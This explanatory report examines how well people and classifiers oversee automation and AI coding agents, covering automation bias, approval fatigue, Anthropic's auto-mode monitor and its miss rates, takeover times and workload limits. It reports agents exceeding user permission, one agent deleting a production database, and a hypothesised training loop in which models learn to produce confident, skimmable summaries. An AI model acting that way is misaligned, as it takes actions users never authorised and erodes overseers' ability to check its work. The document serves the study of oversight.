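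In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) later summarised his position that designers need detailed frameworks based on descriptions of how people actually respond to different levels of automation. Wickens (2017) had replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that adjustments to the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Wickens made one such adjustment in slides presented at NASA in 2021, adding that transparency, meaning a clear view of what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems that come with a high degree of automation. If that is right, the level alone can't predict the outcome, because two systems at the same level may differ greatly in what they show their operators.

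Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that finer scales would predict any better. Kaber had defended levels of automation as handy and as the best that researchers could offer designers for now. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a tool that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it. Their argument is persuasive if the goal is prediction, though a scale can still be useful as a shared vocabulary.

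### Levels in use

Designers and operators who tried to use levels had a more basic problem, because many systems don't have a level. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the Department of Defense. It found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and recommended that the department stop using the levels.

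The Defense Science Board objected to levels of automation partly because a system can be at several levels at once and may change levels during a mission. It also thought that levels draw designers' attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. The board wanted designers to state which functions the person and the computer each perform, how this changes during a mission, and what the design gives up in return for its benefits. It still thought that the military made too little use of automation.

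Several airlines reached a similar conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, on airlines that had written policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system separately and in different combinations, and it isn't obvious whether automatic throttle with manual steering is a higher level than the reverse. After using the policies in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that they had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". They changed the policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

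At a 2014 workshop on oil-drilling automation, a speaker asked whether anyone there found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, but the engineers' technical group had discussed the idea at its previous five or six meetings.

Even careful measurement may not settle a system's level of automation. In 1998, experts assigned levels to six realistic nuclear scenarios. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check those levels, they counted how many automatic controllers, protections and programs had been active, for how long, and how often operators had intervened manually. Depending on which reasonable formula they used, almost any classification of a scenario was possible. If researchers with complete simulator logs can't agree on a level, a company can easily choose the one it prefers.

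### The driving levels

The best-known levels of automation today are for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver supervises and must take over immediately whenever necessary.

*Unsafe At Any Level*, a Communications of the ACM viewpoint by researchers in aviation and military automation, argues that fatal crashes are foreseeable when designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver. The driver must then watch for long periods and react immediately when needed, which people do badly, as experiments on monitoring have long suggested. The viewpoint counts five fatal Tesla crashes, all at Level 2. That count can't show that Level 2 is more dangerous than ordinary driving or another level, because it doesn't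 include the distance driven at each.

Jamieson and Skraaning reject levels because they doubt that a level predicts how skilled crews perform. The viewpoint also rejects levels, but it treats failure as a predictable result of Level 2. The two positions are compatible if performance depends on the people and their tasks. A licensed crew running a procedure has training, colleagues and something to do, while a driver at Level 2 may have none of these for an hour. The risk of a failed takeover also doesn't simply rise with the level, because at Levels 4 and 5 the car is supposed to reach safety without the driver's help.

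SAE describes its levels as a way to classify systems and communicate clearly, and its standard sets no design requirements. If so, much of the criticism applies to how regulators and manufacturers use the levels. But under the standard, levels are also "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended. A car is at Level 2 because its maker expects the driver to supervise it, whether or not drivers do. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the classification also leaves out some systems that take control briefly, such as automatic emergency braking. Sheridan, who helped devise the original ten levels, has since said that he never meant them to prescribe how systems should be designed, and he considers the driving levels a poor fit for their purpose.

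### From an average to a particular system

The best evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from people who have recently learnt a laboratory task and suddenly have to do it by hand. For them, a higher degree of automation is a reasonable warning sign. There is little evidence either way for professionals in realistic settings, and the largest body of it, from nuclear simulators, shows no clear loss. None of the 18 experiments involved anything like a current AI agent, which can take hundreds of varied steps and explain each one in fluent prose.

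Even a well-established trend wouldn't be enough to judge the oversight of a particular system. Defenders of the lumberjack effect stress that it concerns probabilities, so a few experiments that fail to find it don't refute it. By the same reasoning, an overseer may cope well with failures at a high level of automation or badly at a low one. Training, competing tasks and display design can all differ between two systems at the same level.

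The level also leaves out how often the automation goes wrong. Suppose people doing a job mostly by hand make 10 serious errors in every 1,000 cases and catch 6 of them, so 4 get through. A highly automated system makes 2 errors in 1,000 cases, but its overseer catches a quarter of them, so on average 1.5 get through. The catch rate has fallen from 60 to 25 per cent, as the lumberjack effect would suggest, yet less harm results. If another system at the same level made 8 errors and its overseer also caught a quarter, 6 would get through. A regulator going by the level alone would have to give both automated systems the same grade, even though only the first is safer than working by hand and the second is more dangerous.

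## How well do people catch rare failures when they watch or approve?

People who watch automation and people who approve its actions both miss many rare failures, and for similar reasons. When a machine nearly always works, checking it seems like wasted effort, so people check less. Most of the evidence about watchers comes from control rooms, flight simulators and cars. The most direct evidence about approvers is newer and comes from people using a coding agent.

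### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation leaves the people watching it with the hardest parts of a job and takes away the practice they need to do them. The paper discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable may try to automate the job away, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator still has to do the rest, including handling whatever the designers didn't foresee.

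Operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time watching a computer make the adjustments may perform like a beginner again. By the time they take over, the process has probably already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, and they may struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

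Knowledge fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Software companies may now be in a similar situation, since many of their senior developers learned to program before coding agents existed.

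Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 suggesting that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm must monitor for unlikely faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A developer can likewise click "approve" on a command without taking it in.

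Bainbridge also doubted that a watcher could judge the computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it. She called this an "impossible task". The task is more feasible when a decision is hard to make but easy to check, as when a developer can run a program to see whether it works. But checking still takes effort. In one experiment Bainbridge described, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

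Bainbridge's argument implies that better automation makes the overseer's job harder, because operators get less practice as failures become rarer. She thought the most successful systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Her paper draws on other people's research and has no catch rates of its own, but later experiments measured some of the problems she described.

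### Complacency and automation bias in the laboratory

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

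After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed at a constant level were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in performance. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so consistency may be enough to make people complacent, even when the automation isn't excellent.

When people had nothing to do but monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. Monotony therefore can't explain the result, although the sessions were too short to tell us much about Bainbridge's concern with longer watches. People checked too little when they had other tasks to attend to. Someone overseeing a coding agent usually does, since freeing up time for other work is a large part of why people use agents.

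Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, included a group with no automation, which let them see what the automation changed. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. On 100 occasions they had to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

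The aid was correct for 88 events. It failed to announce six others, and for the remaining six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The table shows how many events of each kind the average student handled properly. For the six unannounced events, any response counted as proper, because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
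|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | – |

Students without the aid noticed 97 per cent of the six unannounced events, while students with it noticed only 59 per cent. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid apparently made students check them less.

The students did even worse with wrong instructions, following 65 per cent of them on average. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six. An instruction had no effect until the student pressed the button, so the student was in the loop, much like a developer who approves a command. The same people, at the same screen, therefore missed failures both when they had to spot a problem unprompted and when they had to refuse a bad suggestion.

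Students on average thought the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so simple overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. People can apparently know that a machine makes mistakes and still not feel responsible for catching them.

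Students with the aid still handled more events properly, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for those without it. Keeping the aid and accepting the new errors would make sense if every event mattered equally, but it might not if the aid's mistakes included the one event that could bring down the aircraft.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference. Neither did showing the word "Verify" with each instruction, or telling students beforehand that they must verify everything. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.6 on average against 3.8 for students with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might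 have helped more. Still, a company can't assume that a second approver will catch what the first one misses.

### Drivers who look away

Drivers of partly automated cars are a more familiar example of people monitoring a machine. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Each study compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise.

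With the automation on, drivers looked at the road less and at other things more. The difference was about half a standard deviation, conventionally considered a medium effect. It remained when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel, which drivers might reasonably check more often when supervising the automation. They found no sign that the effect came from journals publishing only striking results.

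There is weaker evidence that drivers using automation take up other activities, such as using a phone. Vasta and Biondi found a small overall increase, but it came mainly from three groups of people in driving simulators. On real roads, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Prior experience may matter. In one of the road studies, drivers who had used such systems before did more of these activities with the automation on, although drivers overall did not.

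Overall, supervising the car was about as mentally demanding as driving it. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around because supervising bores them. This is consistent with the similar workload if drivers find other things to look at and so raise their workload back to a comfortable level.

These studies measured where drivers looked, not whether they caught the car's mistakes. More time looking away from the road probably lowers the chance of noticing a hazard, though a driver who glances at a billboard may still look back in time to brake.

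### Do people lose the skill they need?

The deterioration that Bainbridge feared would take months or years, too long for laboratory experiments to show. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for it among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

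Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors were in the loop throughout. They moved the camera and decided what to do, while the AI only marked suspected growths. If using AI did make the doctors worse at working without it, keeping a person in the loop doesn't necessarily preserve that person's skill.

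Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, gives several reasons for caution about the study. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in sex and other respects, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Every clinic introduced AI at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed that winter.

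Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill that took decades to build. They may instead have changed their habits. Zhou mentions a separate study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the video when AI was marking growths. If that habit persisted when the AI was off, detection could fall without any loss of skill.

Other evidence points the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI, against 36.7 per cent without it. As with Skitka's students, the aid may improve results overall and still leave people less able to manage when it fails. A better-controlled study would be needed to show whether the doctors do lose that ability.

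### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

The most direct evidence on approvers is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. In a test environment, they had to approve or reject commands from the coding agent Claude Code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

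The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic tried the same commands on "auto mode", in which an AI model called a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers stopped six that it had allowed. The other two figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

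| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than using the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. The gap suggests that some commands were hard for both. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better, though, since these testers had to deal with many harmless ones.

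Testers also did worse later in a session, even though they were in the loop with the same authority to refuse throughout. They stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance stayed the same. Unless the number of earlier prompts was randomised, some of the decline might reflect differences between the testers or their tasks, but even the early rate was low.

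Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post from 2026, called this problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect approver would still approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. The planted commands are better evidence, because the researchers knew they should be rejected.

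Users respond very differently to plans than to commands, although they are in the loop for both. They reject 39 per cent of plans, though not necessarily because they have found an error. A plan concerns what the user wants done, while a permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of a technical detail. Approvers may therefore examine a few meaningful decisions more carefully than dozens of small ones.

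Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A company that requires approval for every command may therefore have developers whose settings let commands run without it.

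### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a command and is more likely to recognise a folder that matters. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers stop in their daily work, but it is much better evidence that people can miss an obviously dangerous command while approving others.

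Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it promotes auto mode as a way to let the agent work longer without interruption. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, but researchers with no stake in the product might have chosen different commands or different conditions for the human reviewers.

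The comparison also leaves out false stops, because Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands either the testers or the classifier stopped. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier post describes how the classifier balances missed dangers against false stops. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders those flags.

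| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage almost eliminates false stops but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The figures for false stops come from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' daily work. The figures for misses are less certain because they come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

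Anthropic's evidence from real use points in the same direction as the experiment but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, people choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. In addition, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

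Independent results are less favourable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code's classifier missed more than half of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked over a third of those that didn't.

In its earlier post, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode later became the default on every plan, so most new users will begin on the loop, with the classifier deciding which actions to allow. Whether that makes them safer depends on how carefully they would have read the approval prompts, and the experiment suggests that many would not have read them carefully.

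### From approving to interrupting

Some users seem to have, on their own initiative, changed how they supervise. As described earlier, experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic regards as a change of strategy.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) interprets the same data more sceptically, as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Both interpretations fit the data, because interruptions nearly double but more than nine turns in ten still pass without one.

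Even a real increase might not mean better oversight. Someone who approves each command can correct the agent by rejecting one, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it, so some of the additional interruptions may replace rejections. The figures are also per turn, so if the agent does more in each turn when it doesn't have to ask, interruptions per action may have risen less or even fallen. And people who find the agent frustrating may give up early, so those who reach hundreds of sessions may never have been typical users.

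Relying on the user to interrupt the agent avoids one cause of approval fatigue, because the user no longer has to answer dozens of harmless prompts. But the user then has to notice problems without being prompted. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation did this well when watching was their only task, but poorly when they also had to fly the aircraft. An experienced developer who reads the log closely may therefore be a good overseer, while one who answers email until the agent finishes probably won't be.

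### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes these problems worse. They think that overseeing an agent damages the abilities the overseer needs, and that developers concentrate on what agents can do and leave users to work out how to supervise them.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that a user has several jobs at once. A developer using an agent wants to finish a piece of software, but also has to judge whether each command is safe, remember the agent's plan and foresee what could go wrong. The agent meanwhile produces plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can properly review them, so people take shortcuts. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed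 its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they save time and often work.

Building explicitly on Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues expect users to lose skills over time as well as attention. Someone who lets an agent do the difficult parts of a task gets less practice at judging whether those parts are right, and a beginner may never learn to judge them. The operators Bainbridge described at least had supervision as their job, whereas most people who use an agent are trying to get something else done.

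Training could reinforce the problem. Developers commonly train AI models on people's reactions to the models' output. A tired user might approve a vague plan because it reads well, while an alert user might reject it. If training counts that approval as a success, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then look less closely, and their approvals would become even less reliable evidence that the work is sound. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it in any agent.

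Their paper is a position paper, so it relies on other people's studies. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment fits their claim that approving wears down attention within a session. It doesn't show lasting damage, since a tester who missed a command in the afternoon might have caught it the next morning. They base their claim of lasting damage on evidence such as studies of people who write essays with AI. The colonoscopy results show how hard it is to establish such an effect, even among people who do the same work every day.

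They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but people may adapt in other ways. Some experienced users have already stopped approving every command, and if they do watch closely instead, that could be a sensible response to a task that people do badly.

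Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they note that explanations can be wrong and that a tired user may not read them. They therefore want agents to make users do some of the thinking. A user might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a finished batch of related changes instead of one command at a time. Employers could add breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

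Skitka's students ignored a reminder to verify, so designs that require work from the user may do better than another on-screen warning. But people tend to dislike such designs. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on the machine too much, and developers can often switch off a safeguard they find tiresome.

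## How much time does an overseer need?

Even an attentive overseer can fail if the harm happens too quickly. The time available is the intervention window, which runs from the first available sign of a fault to the moment when stopping it no longer prevents the harm. Within that window, the overseer has to notice the sign, regain awareness of what the system is doing, decide how to respond and act. Whatever time remains is the time margin:

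time margin = intervention window − (time to notice + time to regain awareness + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a coding agent starts uploading a file of customer records to a public website. The file's name appears in the log immediately, and nobody can open the file until the upload finishes 60 seconds later. The developer looks at the log after 25 seconds, takes 20 seconds to work out what the file contains, 5 to decide and 2 to press stop, which leaves a margin of 8 seconds. If the developer is answering an email and first looks at the log after 45 seconds, the margin is −12 seconds, and the records are public before the developer presses stop.

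The sum is only a rough guide because the steps can overlap. In an emergency, people often act before they understand what is happening. Even with a positive margin, the overseer can make the wrong decision.

### How quickly drivers take over

Some of the best measurements come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car drove itself until an alert or a hazard required the driver to take over, and researchers measured how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button.

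The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows how much several factors changed the average when researchers varied them within a study. The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
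|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, perhaps because they use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A takeover time therefore partly reflects how urgent the situation seemed, not just how fast the driver could have been. Practice also affects takeover times, and many of the experiments asked people to take over more than once, whereas a driver in a real emergency may never have done it before.

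An average is also a poor guide to safety because the slowest people are the ones most likely to crash. If drivers had only the average takeover time to intervene, a large share of them would be too late. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how much time would be safe. Some of the studies left out drivers who never reacted, which makes the averages look better than they should. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

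Takeover times in real cars may be shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds.

### Taking the wheel is not being back in control

Researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first action, which they commonly define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers who had little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard.

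Liang and colleagues account for this by adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. They looked at ten studies that suggested how much warning a car should give. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the suggested warnings left them another 6.00 seconds. So about 70 per cent of the time researchers considered necessary came after the driver's first action.

The exact length of the buffer is uncertain. In eight of the ten studies, the suggested warning was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried, so the suggested length partly reflects what they chose to test. Liang and colleagues found that very early warnings can make matters worse, because drivers may take them for false alarms.

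A developer who presses stop, like a driver who has just touched the wheel, still has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do next. The agent may have changed only half the files it was going to change, and the developer has to find out which ones. A company that measures only how quickly its staff press the button will underestimate how much time they need.

### The crash in Tempe

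On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat. Uber expected her to watch the road, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She was on the loop and could take control at any moment by steering or braking.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and from video of the operator.

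| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The system repeatedly changes its classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
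| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the system begins to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 39 miles per hour |

The intervention window closed about two seconds before impact, because the car needed about that long to stop. Before then, someone watching the road would have had 1.9 seconds to act if they first saw the pedestrian as the car left the curve, or 3.5 seconds if they saw her as soon as the radar did. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and so would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

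Even that margin was not generous. Someone who took 2.72 seconds, the average in Zhang and colleagues' studies, would have been somewhere between 0.8 seconds too late and 0.8 seconds early. Someone who took 1.14 seconds, the figure Liang and colleagues calculated for real cars, would have had 0.8 to 2.4 seconds to spare. Both estimates are somewhat optimistic, since the first touch on a brake pedal isn't full braking.

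The operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, which is faster than the average in most experiments. But the last chance to stop the car had passed while she was still looking down. Her phone had been streaming a video throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety practices, several of which had reduced the time available to avoid the crash. The system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. By the time it detected the emergency, the car could no longer stop before hitting her. The system then waited another second without alerting the operator, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency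 braking system, which might have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact.

Some of Uber's changes after the crash were meant to help operators notice problems sooner. It put a second operator back in each car, a role it had removed about five months before the crash. It also installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Cameras were already recording operators at the time of the crash, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

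### Approval and workload

When an action requires approval, the approver can take as long as they need over a single request, because nothing happens until they answer. But if requests keep arriving, the time for each one depends on how many there are. An approver who must keep up with 120 requests an hour can spend an average of at most 30 seconds on each, even with no breaks or other work.

Suppose a proper check takes 90 seconds. The approver can then check 40 of the 120 requests that arrive in an hour, and the other 80 must either wait or go through without a proper check. Over an eight-hour day, that adds up to 640 requests. Letting the queue grow would keep colleagues and customers waiting, which would put pressure on the approver to work faster. This would happen even if the approver's attention never faded.

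The US health insurer Cigna is an extreme example. Its PxDx software uses a company list to check whether the procedure on a doctor's bill matches the patient's diagnosis. The software approves payment for claims that match and sends the rest to a company doctor, who signs the denial. The news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

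At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and that for cheap procedures a review could cost more than paying the bill. A doctor signed every denial, but the number of claims and the cost of staff determined how long each review could take.

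Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures. It said that patients have already had their treatment before the review, so the review doesn't deny anyone care. According to Cigna, the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and a doctor whose claim is denied can appeal or resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also said that its doctors review the claims that don't match. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's) reported Cigna's explanation that the doctors review each of these claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time.

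A former Cigna doctor also mentioned batches of 50, but told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to "click and submit" a whole batch. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the doctors did with each claim. An average of 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open and read a patient's file, so if the figure is right, few of the denials can have involved a medical judgment about the particular patient.

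The denials may still have been correct. If Cigna's list of codes were always right, a doctor's review would add nothing, however long it took, and the accuracy of the decisions would depend on the list, not the doctor. ProPublica described a patient who appealed twice after Cigna denied his claim for a vitamin D test. About seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. One case can't show how often the list is wrong. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal, so errors may rarely come to light.

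The courts have not settled the facts either. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed some claims in a lawsuit over PxDx and let others continue. The order includes the 1.2 seconds only as an allegation. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

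### How many agents can one person supervise?

Workload also limits how many agents a person can supervise at once. Robotics researchers estimate that number with a formula called "fan-out", which comes from work by Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (time an agent can run alone ÷ attention it needs each time) + 1

If each agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's attention, one person can handle up to five agents. While one agent works alone, the person has time to deal with four others (12 ÷ 3 = 4).

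Five agents is an upper limit. Each needs 3 minutes of the person's time in every 15-minute cycle, so together they fill all 15 minutes. This works only if the agents take turns perfectly. If two need help at the same moment, one has to wait, and the person has no spare time to catch up.

The person also can't switch between agents instantly. A developer who returns to an agent after 12 minutes has to remember what it was doing and read what it has done since. Cummings and colleagues extended the formula by adding this time to the attention each agent needs, along with the time an agent waits because the person is busy elsewhere or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If these delays total 3 minutes, the time per agent rises from 3 minutes to 6, and the person can oversee 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3 agents instead of 5.

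For AI agents, the hardest number to find is how long one can run alone. Zhu and Cai caution that the "time horizon" researchers often use to describe an agent's ability doesn't measure how long it can safely run unattended. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours fails at half of the tasks that take a human eight hours, and it might finish or ruin one in twenty minutes. The test tasks are also tidier than most real work.

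Fan-out is also limited as a guide to preventing harm, because "time alone" in robotics usually means how long a robot stays productive without help. A coding agent may do useful work for 12 minutes and still be able to cause serious damage within seconds. One agent deleted a company's production database in about nine seconds.

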